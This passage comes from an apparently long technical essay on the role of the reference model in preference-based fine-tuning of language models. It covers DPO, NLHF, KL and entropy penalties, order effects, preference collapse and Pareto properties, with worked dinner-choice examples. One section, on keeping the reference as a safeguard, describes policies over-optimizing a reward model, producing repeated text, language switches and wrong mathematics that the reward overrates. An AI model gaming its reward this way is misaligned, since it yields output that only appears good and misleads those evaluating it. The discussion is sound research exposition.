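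Hartry Field proposed a repair in 1978. Represent each piece of evidence by a positive factor ℓ(y) for every possibility y, multiply the current probability by that factor, and rescale:

new(y) ∝ old(y) × ℓ(y).

The factor must describe the evidence alone. It may not depend on the probabilities that it revises. Holliday and colleagues show that DPO has this form, with ℓ(y) = exp(r(y)/β). If two batches of comparisons have factors ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, and the policy from the first stage becomes the reference for the second, then

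ρ(y) × ℓ₁(y) × ℓ₂(y) = ρ(y) × ℓ₂(y) × ℓ₁(y),

so the order makes no difference.

NLHF multiplies the reference by exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ). This factor contains π, the policy being computed, and π depends on ρ, so the effect of the second batch depends on what the first one did. This matters once there are three responses, because π drops out of the comparison when there are only two. Holliday and colleagues prove that with three responses NLHF fails commutativity at every τ.

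Their proof uses a voting cycle, restated here with dishes. Each dish starts with probability one third, and τ = 0.5. The first batch is the three-annotator cycle from the dinner example, in which lasagne beats curry, curry beats risotto and risotto beats lasagne. The second batch is a single annotator who ranks lasagne over curry over risotto. If the cycle comes first, it changes nothing, because every dish wins half the time against an even mixture. The single annotator then moves the policy to 0.58 for lasagne, 0.25 for curry and 0.17 for risotto. If the single annotator comes first, lasagne is already the most common opponent when the cycle is applied. Risotto gains because it beats lasagne, and the policy ends at 0.59, 0.22 and 0.19.

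The difference is small here, but it can be total. For one prompt in the CoVal data, Holliday and colleagues split the annotators into two groups and applied NLHF to each in turn, with reference probabilities from the Mistral-Nemo base model and τ = 0.01. One order gave essentially all the probability to the fourth candidate response, and the reverse order gave it to the second. The reference had put nearly all its probability on the first response, which ended with none in either case. The order can matter this much even when the reference probabilities are equal. For another prompt with such a reference, one order gave the first response 98% and the other gave the fourth practically all the probability.

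With each of the three base models, about 18–21% of the 1,399 profiles can be split so that reversing the order of the parts changes the resulting policy by at least 0.01 in total variation distance at τ = 0.01. This distance is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one policy into the other. Among the affected profiles, the median change is at least 0.35 for every model.

The percentage is a lower bound, because Holliday and colleagues kept annotators with identical rankings together and skipped profiles with more than 12 distinct rankings. But a profile counts if any split they checked causes a problem, and its score is the largest effect they found. The figures therefore show how badly order can matter, and randomly dividing the annotators would probably produce smaller effects.

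The effect also appears in trained models. Holliday and colleagues trained models in two stages with Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues designed for NLHF, and found large order effects in at least a third of the cases where the formula predicted them. The formula predicted their size poorly, partly because errors from the first stage grew in the second.

Developers often train in stages, starting each stage from the model the previous one produced. With NLHF, training on one country's annotators and then another's could produce a different model from training in the reverse order, even with the same comparisons. With DPO, the exact optimum would be the same in either order. Holliday and colleagues report order-reversal experiments only for Nash-MD, so how closely real DPO runs follow the theorem is still unknown.

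### More annotators, same prior

A Bayesian reading of DPO requires more than commutativity. A prior should also matter less as evidence accumulates. Suppose someone believes at odds of 1,000 to 1 that b is better than a, and thinks each annotator picks the better response 70% of the time. Each vote for a multiplies the odds in favour of a by 7/3, and each vote for b divides them by 7/3. After ten votes that split 7 to 3, b is still ahead by about 34 to 1. After a hundred votes that split 70 to 30, a is ahead by roughly 500 billion to 1.

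With DPO at β = 0.1, the probability of *a* is 83% in both cases. The fitted reward depends on the share of annotators on each side, not their number, so the reference has the same influence whether ten people vote or ten million.

For the same reason, training in stages gives a different result from training on all the data at once. With an even reference, β = 1 and 70% support for a, a second round of training raised a from 70% to 84%. Pooling both rounds' comparisons and training once would leave it at 70%. In ordinary conditioning, learning two facts in sequence gives the same result as learning them together.

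Holliday and colleagues define a version of the Borda count that also passes this test. It multiplies ρ(y) by exp(cB(y)), where B(y) is the response's total Borda score and c is a fixed constant. (They write the constant as η, which here stands for comparison sharpness.) Total scores add up across annotators, so applying the rule in two stages gives the same result as one pooled stage, and a consistent lead eventually overwhelms any reference that gives every response a nonzero probability. This rule resembles Bayesian learning more closely than DPO does.

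DPO's growing confidence as votes accumulate makes sense if one response is in fact better and annotators sometimes misjudge which. But if annotators want different things, a 70% majority among ten million people is still a 70% majority, and it would be odd to treat the other three million as measurement error. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time, and concede that this diversity makes a ground truth for the reward model problematic. Their prior has the same problem, since there may be no single truth for it to be a belief about.

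Decision theory separates beliefs about the world from preferences over outcomes. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) argues that developers should often train a model to produce accurate probabilities first and apply preferences afterwards, because the same probabilities remain useful when objectives change. The argument is weaker when people find raw probabilities too laborious to use. On Gans's account, RLHF tilts a distribution according to a preference and the reward is not a likelihood, so we can describe training without treating desires as evidence.

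### What the reference's probabilities measure

A prior should carry information about what is being estimated. ρ(lasagne) = 0.6 means that the model would write "lasagne" 60% of the time, which depends heavily on how often similar text appeared in training. If ρ were a prior over which response is best, 0.6 should instead mean something like 60% confidence that lasagne is the best response.

Length matters as well, because each additional token usually lowers a response's probability. If the typical token has probability one half, a response that is ten tokens longer starts about 1,000 times less probable. At β = 0.1 it would need the support of 67% of annotators to catch up, for no reason connected with its quality. (Long responses as a group may still be common, because there are so many more of them.)

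These numbers can be extreme, as they are for the CoVal references. In the first order-reversal example, Mistral-Nemo's probabilities for the three less likely responses were between about 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻²⁶. Nobody should be that sure which of four responses people will like best. The references were base models, and fine-tuning might narrow the gaps, but multiplying probabilities over hundreds of tokens will still tend to produce very large ratios.

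The best reply is that most of the information in a reference is about responses annotators never see. Nearly every possible string of tokens is gibberish, and ρ gives these strings almost no probability. Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity, but they also say pretrained models reproduce the offensiveness, social bias and dishonesty of their training data.

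The reference usually reflects some human judgments too. Supervised fine-tuning uses what *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) calls "curated demonstration data", so people decided what a good answer looks like before any annotator compared two answers. Won and colleagues note that developers commonly fine-tune the reference on the preferred responses from the comparison data. That makes ρ more informative about quality, but it uses the same judgments twice, in the prior and in the evidence.

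The reference is probably a good prior for whether a string is a competent answer, but a poor one for people's preferences among competent answers, which annotators spend most of their time judging.

A more modest Bayesian reading avoids the problem. In BRAIn's version, the posterior describes what the model would write given that its response is good. The prior then only has to describe what the model writes, and ρ does that perfectly. But this reading no longer gives a reason to want the posterior. If lasagne is common in the reference because recipe sites mention it often, it will be common among the good responses for the same reason.

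### Accuracy and entitlement

The formula is the same whether we call ρ a prior or a status quo, so we can't find out which it is by training a model. The choice affects what would count as a good reason to change ρ.

We can test a prior's accuracy and correct it if it is wrong. For example, we could collect pairs of responses in which the reference makes one response 1,000 times as probable as the other, and ask people which they prefer. If they chose the more probable response only 55% of the time, the reference would be a badly overconfident prior, and a Bayesian who had used it would have to replace it with a flatter one.

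Someone defending a status quo could accept that result. An existing law doesn't lose its standing because it was a poor predictor of how a referendum would go. Its defenders argue that it is entitled to stay, for instance because people agreed to it or have made plans that depend on it. It is hard to see who could make such a claim for the word frequencies of a pretrained model. The claim is stronger when the reference is a model already in use, because its users have built their work around how it behaves now.

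## Whether the reference is a bias to remove or a safeguard to keep

If nobody can justify preserving a pretrained model's word frequencies, perhaps developers should stop training towards them. Jiancong Xiao, Weijie Su and colleagues make this case in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Their objection applies even to an "oracle" reward model, which represents human preferences perfectly. More comparisons or better annotators wouldn't help in that case, because the optimum itself is wrong. They argue that stopping training early reduces the error but can't eliminate it, for the same reason.

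### What the reference does to a perfect reward

Xiao and colleagues judge a policy by whether it matches preferences, which they define as

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(z)),

where the sum runs over all responses z. For the dinner question, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, a matching policy answers lasagne 9% of the time, curry 24% and risotto 67%. Its odds between any two dishes are the odds with which annotators choose between them.

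KL-regularized training usually misses this target. Take two responses, and let p be the share of annotators who prefer a to b. Let q be the reference's probability of a when it gives one of the two, so that q = ρ(a)/(ρ(a) + ρ(b)). At β = 1, the policy's corresponding probability is

qp / (qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)).

Annotators choose curry over lasagne 73% of the time. The reference assigns curry half the probability of lasagne, so q is one third and the formula gives 58%.

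The result approaches zero or one as q does, whatever annotators prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case "preference collapse." To find out how often references have q near zero or one, they sampled two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities. For both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, q was usually close to zero or one, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that differences in response length are responsible.

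This evidence concerns pairs of exact strings. A model can express the same opinion in thousands of wordings, each with a tiny probability, so a lopsided q for most pairs doesn't show that the model has dropped minority opinions.

Changing the way training measures distance from the reference doesn't solve the problem. An f-divergence averages f(π(y)/ρ(y)) over responses drawn from the reference, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The KL divergence is the case f(u) = u log u. If training maximizes expected reward minus β times an f-divergence, then every response with positive probability satisfies

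r(y) − β f′(π(y)/ρ(y)) = λ,

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. When f is strictly convex, two responses with equal rewards must have equal probability ratios. So if annotators split evenly between lasagne and curry, lasagne stays twice as likely as curry under any of these penalties.

Xiao and colleagues add that the other f-divergences have a disadvantage, since only the KL penalty reproduces annotators' preferences when the reference is uniform and β = 1. For example, if 90% of annotators preferred a response, the χ² divergence, with f(u) = (u − 1)², would give it a probability of 77%.

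### Replacing the penalty with entropy

Xiao and colleagues then worked out which penalty would produce a matching policy. Suppose training adds a term R, which depends on the probability of the response, to the reward and maximizes Σ π(y)(r(y) + R(π(y))). At the optimum, r + R(π) + πR′(π) has the same value for every response. Preference matching also requires that r = log π plus a constant. Combining the two conditions gives

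R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + constant.

The left side is the derivative of πR(π), so integrating and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The last two terms add the same amount to every policy's score, so they don't affect which policy scores highest. The remaining term is −log π, and its average under the policy is the Shannon entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y). Entropy is larger when a policy spreads its probability more widely. Preference matching therefore means maximizing expected reward plus entropy, with a weight of one on the entropy. A KL penalty has this form only if β = 1 and the reference is uniform.

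In practice β is usually much smaller. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1 and point out that β does two jobs at once. The KL penalty can be split as

−β KL(π‖ρ) = β H(π) + β Σ π(y) log ρ(y).

The first term rewards variety, and the second rewards responses that the reference finds likely. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the first term its own weight α, so that the optimum becomes

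π(y) ∝ ρ(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α).

The table applies these formulas to two responses when 70% of annotators prefer a. Each entry is the probability that the policy gives to a.

| Reference odds for b against a | KL penalty, β = 1 | KL penalty, β = 0.1 | Split penalty, α = 1, β = 0.1 | Entropy alone, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 70% | 99.98% | 70% | 70% |
| 9 to 1 | 21% | 99.8% | 65% | 70% |
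| 1,000 to 1 | 0.2% | 83% | 54% | 70% |

The KL penalty misses 70% for two separate reasons. A skewed reference pulls the result towards b, and a small β exaggerates any majority. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to maximizing expected reward, which the KL penalty opposes. The first row of the table supports the second explanation, because with an even reference a heavier penalty gives more variety. But a heavier penalty also strengthens the pull of a skewed reference, which is a good reason to split the two terms.

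The KL optimum can even be more varied than the matching policy. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures concentration by the chance that two independent draws give the same response. For the dinner question, this chance is 51% under the matching policy and 34% under the KL optimum at β = 1, because the reference lowers the probability of risotto, the favourite. The same paper separates the gap between the optimum and the human distribution from errors caused by limited data and imperfect training. Only those errors can shrink as data accumulates.

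### The demand for invariance

Li, Lan and Qi (2025) argue in *InSPO* that an optimal policy must both match proportions and stay the same when developers pick a different reference, because otherwise what counts as optimal is "relative and transient".

Their proof that existing methods fail this test concerns a different role of the reference. They describe RLHF and DPO as seeking responses that do well in comparisons with responses drawn from ρ, and they leave the KL penalty out of that goal. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the choice of reference doesn't change which response is best, since the response with the highest reward does best against any reference. The choice matters when preferences form a cycle. In the three-annotator cycle from the dinner example, risotto does best against a reference that nearly always answers "lasagne", while lasagne does best against one that nearly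 always answers "curry".

Li and colleagues propose a policy that is given the competing response and picks one that beats it. If the competing response is "lasagne", the policy answers "risotto", no matter how often the reference would have offered lasagne. They prove that this ideal policy does not depend on the reference.

The model that people use is another matter. It sees only the prompt, because Li and colleagues supply the competing response during training and remove it afterwards. Their training objective also brings back the KL penalty, with the solution

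π(y | y′) ∝ ρ(y) exp(r(y, y′)/β),

where y′ is the competing response. The reference keeps its head start here. They report better win rates when they add their method to several relatives of DPO, and that may well be because seeing a competitor helps a model learn. It isn't evidence that they have made the result independent of the reference.

### Where the reward is reliable

The case for keeping the reference is that real reward models can be wrong. Annotators typically compare responses that the fine-tuned model wrote, so the reward model learns to judge that kind of text, and its scores for very different text are extrapolations. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which covers a family of models used largely to generate images, similarly recommends collecting comparison pairs from models close to the intended policy, to make the reward more reliable where training will use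 it.

The theory in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) measures the reward's accuracy on pairs of responses drawn from the reference, and limits the trained policy's KL divergence from that reference. A performance guarantee can then depend on how well the reference covers policies within this limit, with no assumptions about policies further away.

Without a limit on how far the policy can move from the reference model, training can lead it to produce text that the reward model overrates. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists examples: repeated text, sudden switches of language, too many special characters, and readable mathematical reasoning that ends in very wrong answers. He says most RLHF implementations as of 2026 penalize the KL divergence from a reference policy.

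The closed form shows how much protection the penalty gives. Suppose a garbled response is 10²⁰ times less probable under the reference than a sensible one. At β = 0.1, the garbled response needs a reward more than 4.6 higher to become the more probable one under the policy. At β = 0.01, the threshold is 0.46. However, a good response that is just as improbable under the reference needs the same extra reward, because the penalty depends only on how improbable a response is, not on whether it is nonsense or original.

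Staying close to the starting model may also preserve what it already knows. Lambert reports that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found that the KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the new task, predicted how much models forgot of earlier tasks (R² = 0.96). Models trained with reinforcement learning tended to stay close to the starting model even without an explicit penalty, so the result is more direct evidence for limiting the divergence than for any particular KL weight.

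### Training without the reference

Xiao and colleagues ran into this problem when their first method replaced the KL penalty with an entropy term. On OPT-1.3B, the method produced text that didn't read like human language. They measured a perplexity of 2,343.56, against about 7 for KL-regularized training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. An entropy term raises perplexity by design, but not usually by this much. On the larger Llama-2-7B, the difference was much smaller, 7.15 against 5.48.

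Xiao and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible responses, nearly all meaningless, and that the reward model may not score meaningless text properly. A rough calculation suggests that the first problem alone makes preference matching over all strings a bad target, even with an excellent reward model. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. Suppose that a million of them are good answers, each with a reward 50 higher than the gibberish. Annotators would then choose gibberish over a good answer about once in 5 × 10²¹ comparisons. Yet a policy that matched these preferences exactly would give a good answer less than once in 10¹⁹ attempts, because there are so many more gibberish strings.

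Their repaired method uses the reference as a filter. Training applies the entropy term where the reference assigns a probability above some threshold, and the usual KL penalty elsewhere. They state the rule for whole responses, but almost no long response would reach their thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, so the rule presumably operates on single tokens. They concede that this way of deciding what counts as natural text is "somewhat arbitrary".

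To test it, they sampled pairs of responses and computed the KL divergence between the policy's preference within each pair and the reward model's. A perfect match would score zero. These were the results in 2024:

| Model and setting | KL-regularized training | Repaired method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1, threshold 0.3 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 0.1, threshold 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1, threshold 0.5 | 1.16 | 0.68 |

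The first row shows a 29% improvement, but 1.57 is still far from a match. A policy would get the same score by putting all its probability on a response to which the reward model assigned only 21%.

In the first row, the average response also grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79 even though the method was meant to encourage variety. Several of the repaired models averaged 253 to 257 tokens, which suggests that many responses reached a length limit. Responses of equal length tend to have less extreme probability ratios, so some of the improvement may come from length rather than from better representation of preferences.

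Later experiments give mixed support for entropy. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Their split penalty increased variety with less damage to quality than the usual method, sampling from a DPO model at a higher temperature, which flattens the probabilities of individual tokens. In one example, the DPO model kept naming a fictional doctor Amelia, and raising the temperature to 1.4 produced strings that weren't words. But the split penalty worked best between α = β and α = 1, and the setting that should have given proportional representation reduced quality.

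Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested an entropy bonus without any reference penalty. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize posts, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the results with reference summaries. At a learning rate that worked well for KL-regularized training, all three models over-optimized the reward whatever the weight on entropy. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest model improved on its starting point, but it did about as well without the entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its starting point at either of two low learning rates, with any entropy weight they tried.

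Their explanation is that a KL penalty grows as the policy drifts and so pulls it back towards the reference. An entropy bonus does the reverse, because it rewards a response more as it becomes less probable. They ran each configuration only once, on one task, so the odd result that the middle-sized model did worst may be due to chance. They also didn't measure whether the policies matched preferences. Still, the experiment is a fairly direct test, and it found that entropy couldn't replace the reference as a safeguard in this setting.

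Developers can train without a reference if the responses are fixed in advance. SimPO, a 2024 method, learns from recorded comparisons much as DPO does, but its loss contains no reference probabilities. Çağatan and Akgün show that SimPO's basic form follows from maximizing reward plus entropy. SimPO adds a correction for length and a fixed margin by which the preferred response should outscore the other. Çağatan and Akgün think that these additions and the fixed data partly substitute for a reference. The starting model still matters in practice, since training begins from it and the recorded responses often come from a similar model.

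### A uniform default

Replacing the KL penalty with entropy changes the default without removing it. With k possible responses, the uniform distribution U gives each a probability of 1/k, and

KL(π‖U) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) × k) = log k − H(π).

Since log k is a constant, adding entropy to the reward is the same as penalizing divergence from U. Xiao and colleagues note this equivalence and consider an explicit uniform penalty impractical for language models because k is too large. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* treats a uniform reference as an option suited to exploration and a pretrained reference as an option for preserving existing behaviour.

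A uniform default restores neutrality between strings, because every string starts with the same probability, but people mostly care about the answers that the strings express. Suppose there are nine ways to recommend lasagne and one way to recommend curry, and annotators are indifferent between all ten. The entropy-regularized optimum then recommends lasagne 90% of the time.

This is a realistic worry, because language models produce many near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of variants of an answer often reflects how developers sampled and filtered responses as much as what people prefer. They describe a correction for reward learning, by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues, that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others. To use it, developers must choose how to measure similarity and which responses count as possible. A uniform default over answers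 would need similar choices, so whoever made them would be setting the default.

Longer responses also have an advantage, because each additional token multiplies the number of possible strings by the size of the vocabulary. Çağatan and Akgün divided their entropy bonus by response length because a policy could otherwise increase the bonus by writing more. A reference model is a crude default, but it at least gives most of its probability to readable text of ordinary length.

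### Removing annotators' bias

Sometimes the bias comes from the annotators, and the reference corrects it. Suppose annotators tend to favour answers signed with a woman's name, regardless of quality. DPO treats every such choice as evidence of quality and trains the model to sign that way. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) gives each annotator k a bias parameter θₖ. When the model predicts that annotator's choice, it adds θₖ to the reward of any response with the declared attribute. The parameter accounts for the annotator's preference for the attribute, so the policy doesn't have to learn it.

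The comparisons provide only part of the information this method needs. If one annotator chooses the signed answer more often than another on the same pairs, we can estimate the difference between their biases. But adding a constant c to the reward of every response with the attribute and subtracting c from every θₖ leaves all predicted choices unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the comparisons whether the attribute makes an answer better or all the annotators share a bias towards it.

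The choice of c has a large effect on the policy, since moving c from the bias parameters into the reward multiplies the odds of a response with the attribute by e^(c/β). Ferrara and colleagues propose that developers either keep the reference's rate of producing the attribute, which is the default, or set a target rate, such as one half. They call this a "normative decision" that the labels do not determine.

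For their main test they added signatures to existing responses and simulated 60 annotators with known biases. These were the rates at which Llama-3.1-8B signed with names from the favoured group:

| Attribute | Reference | DPO | BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman-coded name | 0.465 | 0.967 | 0.492 |
| Black-coded name | 0.521 | 0.986 | 0.555 |

BA-DPO removed about 95% and 93% of the shifts DPO had caused, without lowering the score from a separate judge model. With real annotators who favoured longer answers, DPO added 68 tokens to the average response, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. Length is a harder case because a longer answer is sometimes better.

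The signature experiment makes the reference look better than it might elsewhere. Ferrara and colleagues built the data so that the reference would sign with each group's names about equally often, so returning to its rate was nearly the same as reaching parity. If the reference had used woman-coded names 20% of the time, the default setting would have aimed for 20%. They acknowledge that this setting keeps any bias the reference already has. When votes leave a question open, BA-DPO defaults to the reference's behavior, which is very close to how a status quo works in a vote.

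### Should probabilities mirror preferences?

Xiao and colleagues call the reference's influence a bias because they compare the policy with the proportions in which people prefer each response. Someone who wants the model to always give the best answer would use a different target. Suppose 70% of people prefer one of two responses and the reference gives both equal probability. At β = 0.1, the policy gives the preferred response a probability of 99.98%. This greatly exaggerates the 70% preference, but it is close to ideal for always giving the best answer if the majority is right.

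The case for mirroring is strongest on questions of opinion. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey about the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If a model gave the first answer 99% of the time, almost no one who asked would see the answers chosen by the other 45%.

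Mirroring would be a strange way to inform any one of those people, though. Someone who asks once gets a single view chosen at random, perhaps the one that 10% hold. A response that set out all four views would tell them more, and annotators could vote for it if it were among the options. Proportional probabilities make more sense when the concern is the combined effect of millions of conversations, or for tasks such as fiction, where people want variety for its own sake.

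On factual questions, mirroring would reproduce annotators' mistakes. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate in their training data, much of it thought to be random error, and suggest this is one reason quality fell at high values of α. Xiao and colleagues accept the point and want preference matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer.

Even a perfect reward would not settle the disagreement. People who value the KL penalty only as protection against reward errors could drop it, and the model would answer "risotto" every time. Xiao and colleagues would keep the entropy term, and 9% of people would still get the answer "lasagne". Neither policy would use the reference. The methods tested here apply the same weights to every prompt, so a setting that represents opinions in proportion to how common they are will also tend to give wrong answers in proportion to annotators'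 mistakes.

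## What unanimous preference guarantees

When annotators disagree, people can reasonably argue about how far the reference should affect whose preferences prevail. There is much less to argue about when every annotator prefers one response to another. The Pareto axiom covers this unanimous case, and we could apply it by requiring the preferred response to have the higher reward, the higher probability ratio π(y)/ρ(y), or the higher final probability π(y). DPO satisfies the first two requirements under fairly mild assumptions, but whether it satisfies the third depends on the reference.

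### Rewards and probability ratios

Halpern and colleagues derive the first guarantee from the Borda count. If every annotator ranks a above b, then anyone who prefers b to some third response z also prefers a to z, so a wins at least as large a share of its comparisons with z as b does. Response a also wins every comparison with b, so its Borda score is higher. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry reward follows the Borda order, so it also ranks a above b.

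This argument assumes that both responses in a comparison come from the same pool and that a random annotator judges them. Lopsided data can reverse the result. Suppose everyone prefers a to b, but ten annotators who rank c first see only a and c, and ten who rank c last see only b and c. The data also include one comparison each in which a beats b, a beats c and c beats b. In these 23 comparisons, a mostly loses to c and b mostly beats c, so b's fitted strength is about 21 times a's.

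With evenly collected data, the second guarantee follows from the first because the probability ratios have the same order as the rewards at every β. Training therefore raises the odds of a against b whenever everyone prefers a to b.

It may still lower the probability of a. In the dinner example at β = 0.1, curry became more probable relative to lasagne, but its own probability fell from 0.30 to 0.0001 because risotto had a higher reward than either.

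NLHF also satisfies the axiom for probability ratios, which follows from its equation π(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ). If everyone ranks a above b, then a does at least as well as b against every opponent and strictly better against a and b. Therefore, a's win rate against π exceeds b's by at least (π(a) + π(b))/2, whatever π is.

### When the reference outweighs everyone

Two annotators and three responses are enough to show that the final probabilities can reverse a unanimous preference. The first annotator ranks the responses a, b, c from best to worst, and the second ranks them c, a, b. Both prefer a to b, but they disagree on how c compares with each of the other two.

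The Bradley–Terry fit chooses strengths so that each response's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Response a has three wins, c has two and b has one. If we set s(c) = 1, the equation for c is

2/(1 + s(a)) + 2/(1 + s(b)) = 2,

which simplifies to s(a) × s(b) = 1. Substituting this into the equation for a gives s³ − s² − s − 3 = 0, where s = s(a). The only real solution is about 2.13. The strengths are therefore 2.13 for a, 0.47 for b and 1 for c.

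Now suppose the reference is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). At β = 1, we multiply each reference probability by the corresponding strength, which gives 0.213, 0.376 and 0.1, and divide by their sum. The table also shows the result for a smaller β and for NLHF.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Probability ratio, DPO, β = 1 | 3.09 | 0.68 | 1.45 |
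| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.9995 | 0.000002 | 0.0005 |
| NLHF, τ = 1 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| NLHF, τ = 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

Both annotators prefer a to b, but b is eight times as likely as a under the reference model. At β = 1, optimization raises the probability of a relative to b by a factor of only 4.5, so b remains the most probable response. Once β falls below about 0.73, a becomes more probable than b.

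At β = 0.1, the common default for DPO, the factor of 4.5 is raised to the tenth power, which gives about 3.7 million. If the reference favours b by more than that, b would still be more likely after training. For one prompt in the CoVal data, Holliday and colleagues report Qwen2.5-7B probabilities that make one candidate response about six billion times as likely as another. With the strengths in this example, the response Qwen favours would still be about 1,600 times as likely as the other after training.

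Having a thousand people hold each ranking would change nothing, since the fit depends only on shares.

The factor is only 4.5 because the fitted model predicts an 82% majority for a over b instead of a unanimous one. Fitting the unanimous preference perfectly would require an infinite reward gap between a and b, but the annotators split evenly between each of them and c, which pulls their rewards closer together. The fitted model therefore predicts that a beats c 68% of the time and b beats c 32% of the time.

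We can state exactly when the preferred response ends up more probable. As with the threshold for two responses, it does so when

ρ(b)/ρ(a) < (s(a)/s(b))^(1/β).

A simpler sufficient condition is that the reference already ranks responses in the same order as the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, note that the trained policy then keeps this order. It does so because it multiplies two quantities that both increase with reward. For a single unanimous pair, it's enough that ρ(a) ≥ ρ(b). A uniform reference always meets the condition. A pretrained reference meets it only if it already ranks the two responses as the annotators do, in which case training wasn't needed to order them correctly.

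### When unanimity overrides the reference

Removing c from the example changes the result. Both annotators prefer a to b, so there is no finite best fit. Under the extension that Holliday and colleagues give for such cases, a receives all the probability even if the reference model favoured b by a billion to one.

In the full example, b has a nonzero probability because the first annotator prefers b to c and the second prefers c to a. Together, these preferences form the chain of wins from b to a that a finite fit requires. Adding c therefore raises the probability of b from zero to 0.55 at β = 1, although neither annotator changed their mind about a and b.

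The extension also covers groups of responses. It finds the smallest group whose members nobody ranks below any response outside it, gives zero probability to everything outside, and applies the usual rule within the group. If everyone ranks lasagne and curry above risotto but people disagree about which of the two is better, the policy never answers "risotto", and the reference still affects the odds between lasagne and curry.

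This exception creates a sharp jump in the probability after training. Suppose ten people compare two responses, a and b, the reference model makes b 1,000 times as likely as a, and β = 1. The probability of a after training is 0.9% if nine of them prefer it and 100% if all ten do.

Real training runs stop after a limited number of steps, so they only move towards that limit. Some methods add a penalty on large rewards to the loss, which would also keep the fit finite and allow the reference model to affect the result again. But the lack of a finite fit is not especially rare in small samples, and nearly 6% of the CoVal profiles fail the condition for one.

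NLHF has no such exception. Win rates lie between zero and one, so at a given τ even complete agreement can multiply the odds by only a limited factor. This is why a response that everyone preferred could have a probability of just 13% in the earlier two-response calculation at τ = 0.1.

### Could everyone do better?

One stricter version of the Pareto axiom requires that a response have zero probability whenever everyone prefers some other response to it. DPO and NLHF violate this whenever the fit is finite and the reference model gives every response positive probability, because the formula multiplies each reference probability by a positive factor.

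In the example at β = 1, moving all of b's probability to a would give (0.85, 0, 0.15). Both annotators would prefer this policy, however strongly they feel about c. At β = 0.1, the same shift would change only two answers in a million, which hardly matters.

Someone who values the penalty would object that the move raises the KL divergence from 0.19 to 1.89. A fairer test might compare only policies that are equally close to the reference. We can call a policy efficient at its distance if no policy with the same or a smaller KL divergence gives every annotator at least as much expected utility and at least one of them more.

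The KL-regularized optimum passes this test if the reward is a positively weighted sum of annotators' utilities,

r(y) = w₁u₁(y) + w₂u₂(y) + … , with every weight above zero.

Suppose some policy were better for everyone than the optimum and no farther from the reference model. Its expected reward would be higher, because every term in the sum would be at least as large and at least one would be larger, and its KL penalty would be no larger. It would therefore score higher than the optimum on the regularized objective, which is impossible.

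A plain average of utilities has this form. Aouad and colleagues use it as their target and cite John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which gives conditions under which social preferences must follow the sum of individual utilities. But a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to comparisons may not be a weighted sum of utilities.

To see how it can fail, suppose 60% of people rank lasagne, risotto, curry and 40% rank curry, risotto, lasagne. Everyone gives their favourite a utility of 1, risotto 0.9 and their least favourite 0. If they report their rankings without error, the fitted rewards are 0.27 for lasagne, 0 for risotto and −0.27 for curry. These rewards equal 0.27 times the majority's utility minus 0.27 times the minority's, so the minority's utility has a negative weight.

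The next table compares the optimum for a uniform reference and β = 1 with another policy, found by shifting some probability to risotto.

| | Optimal policy | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Lasagne | 0.427 | 0.390 |
| Risotto | 0.325 | 0.374 |
| Curry | 0.248 | 0.236 |
| Majority's expected utility | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Minority's expected utility | 0.541 | 0.573 |
| KL divergence from the reference | 0.0242 | 0.0228 |

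Both groups are better off under the alternative, which is also closer to the reference. The gains are small, but they mean the fit is not efficient. As in the earlier bargaining example, the fit misses these gains because rankings don't show that the compromise is nearly as good as each group's favourite.

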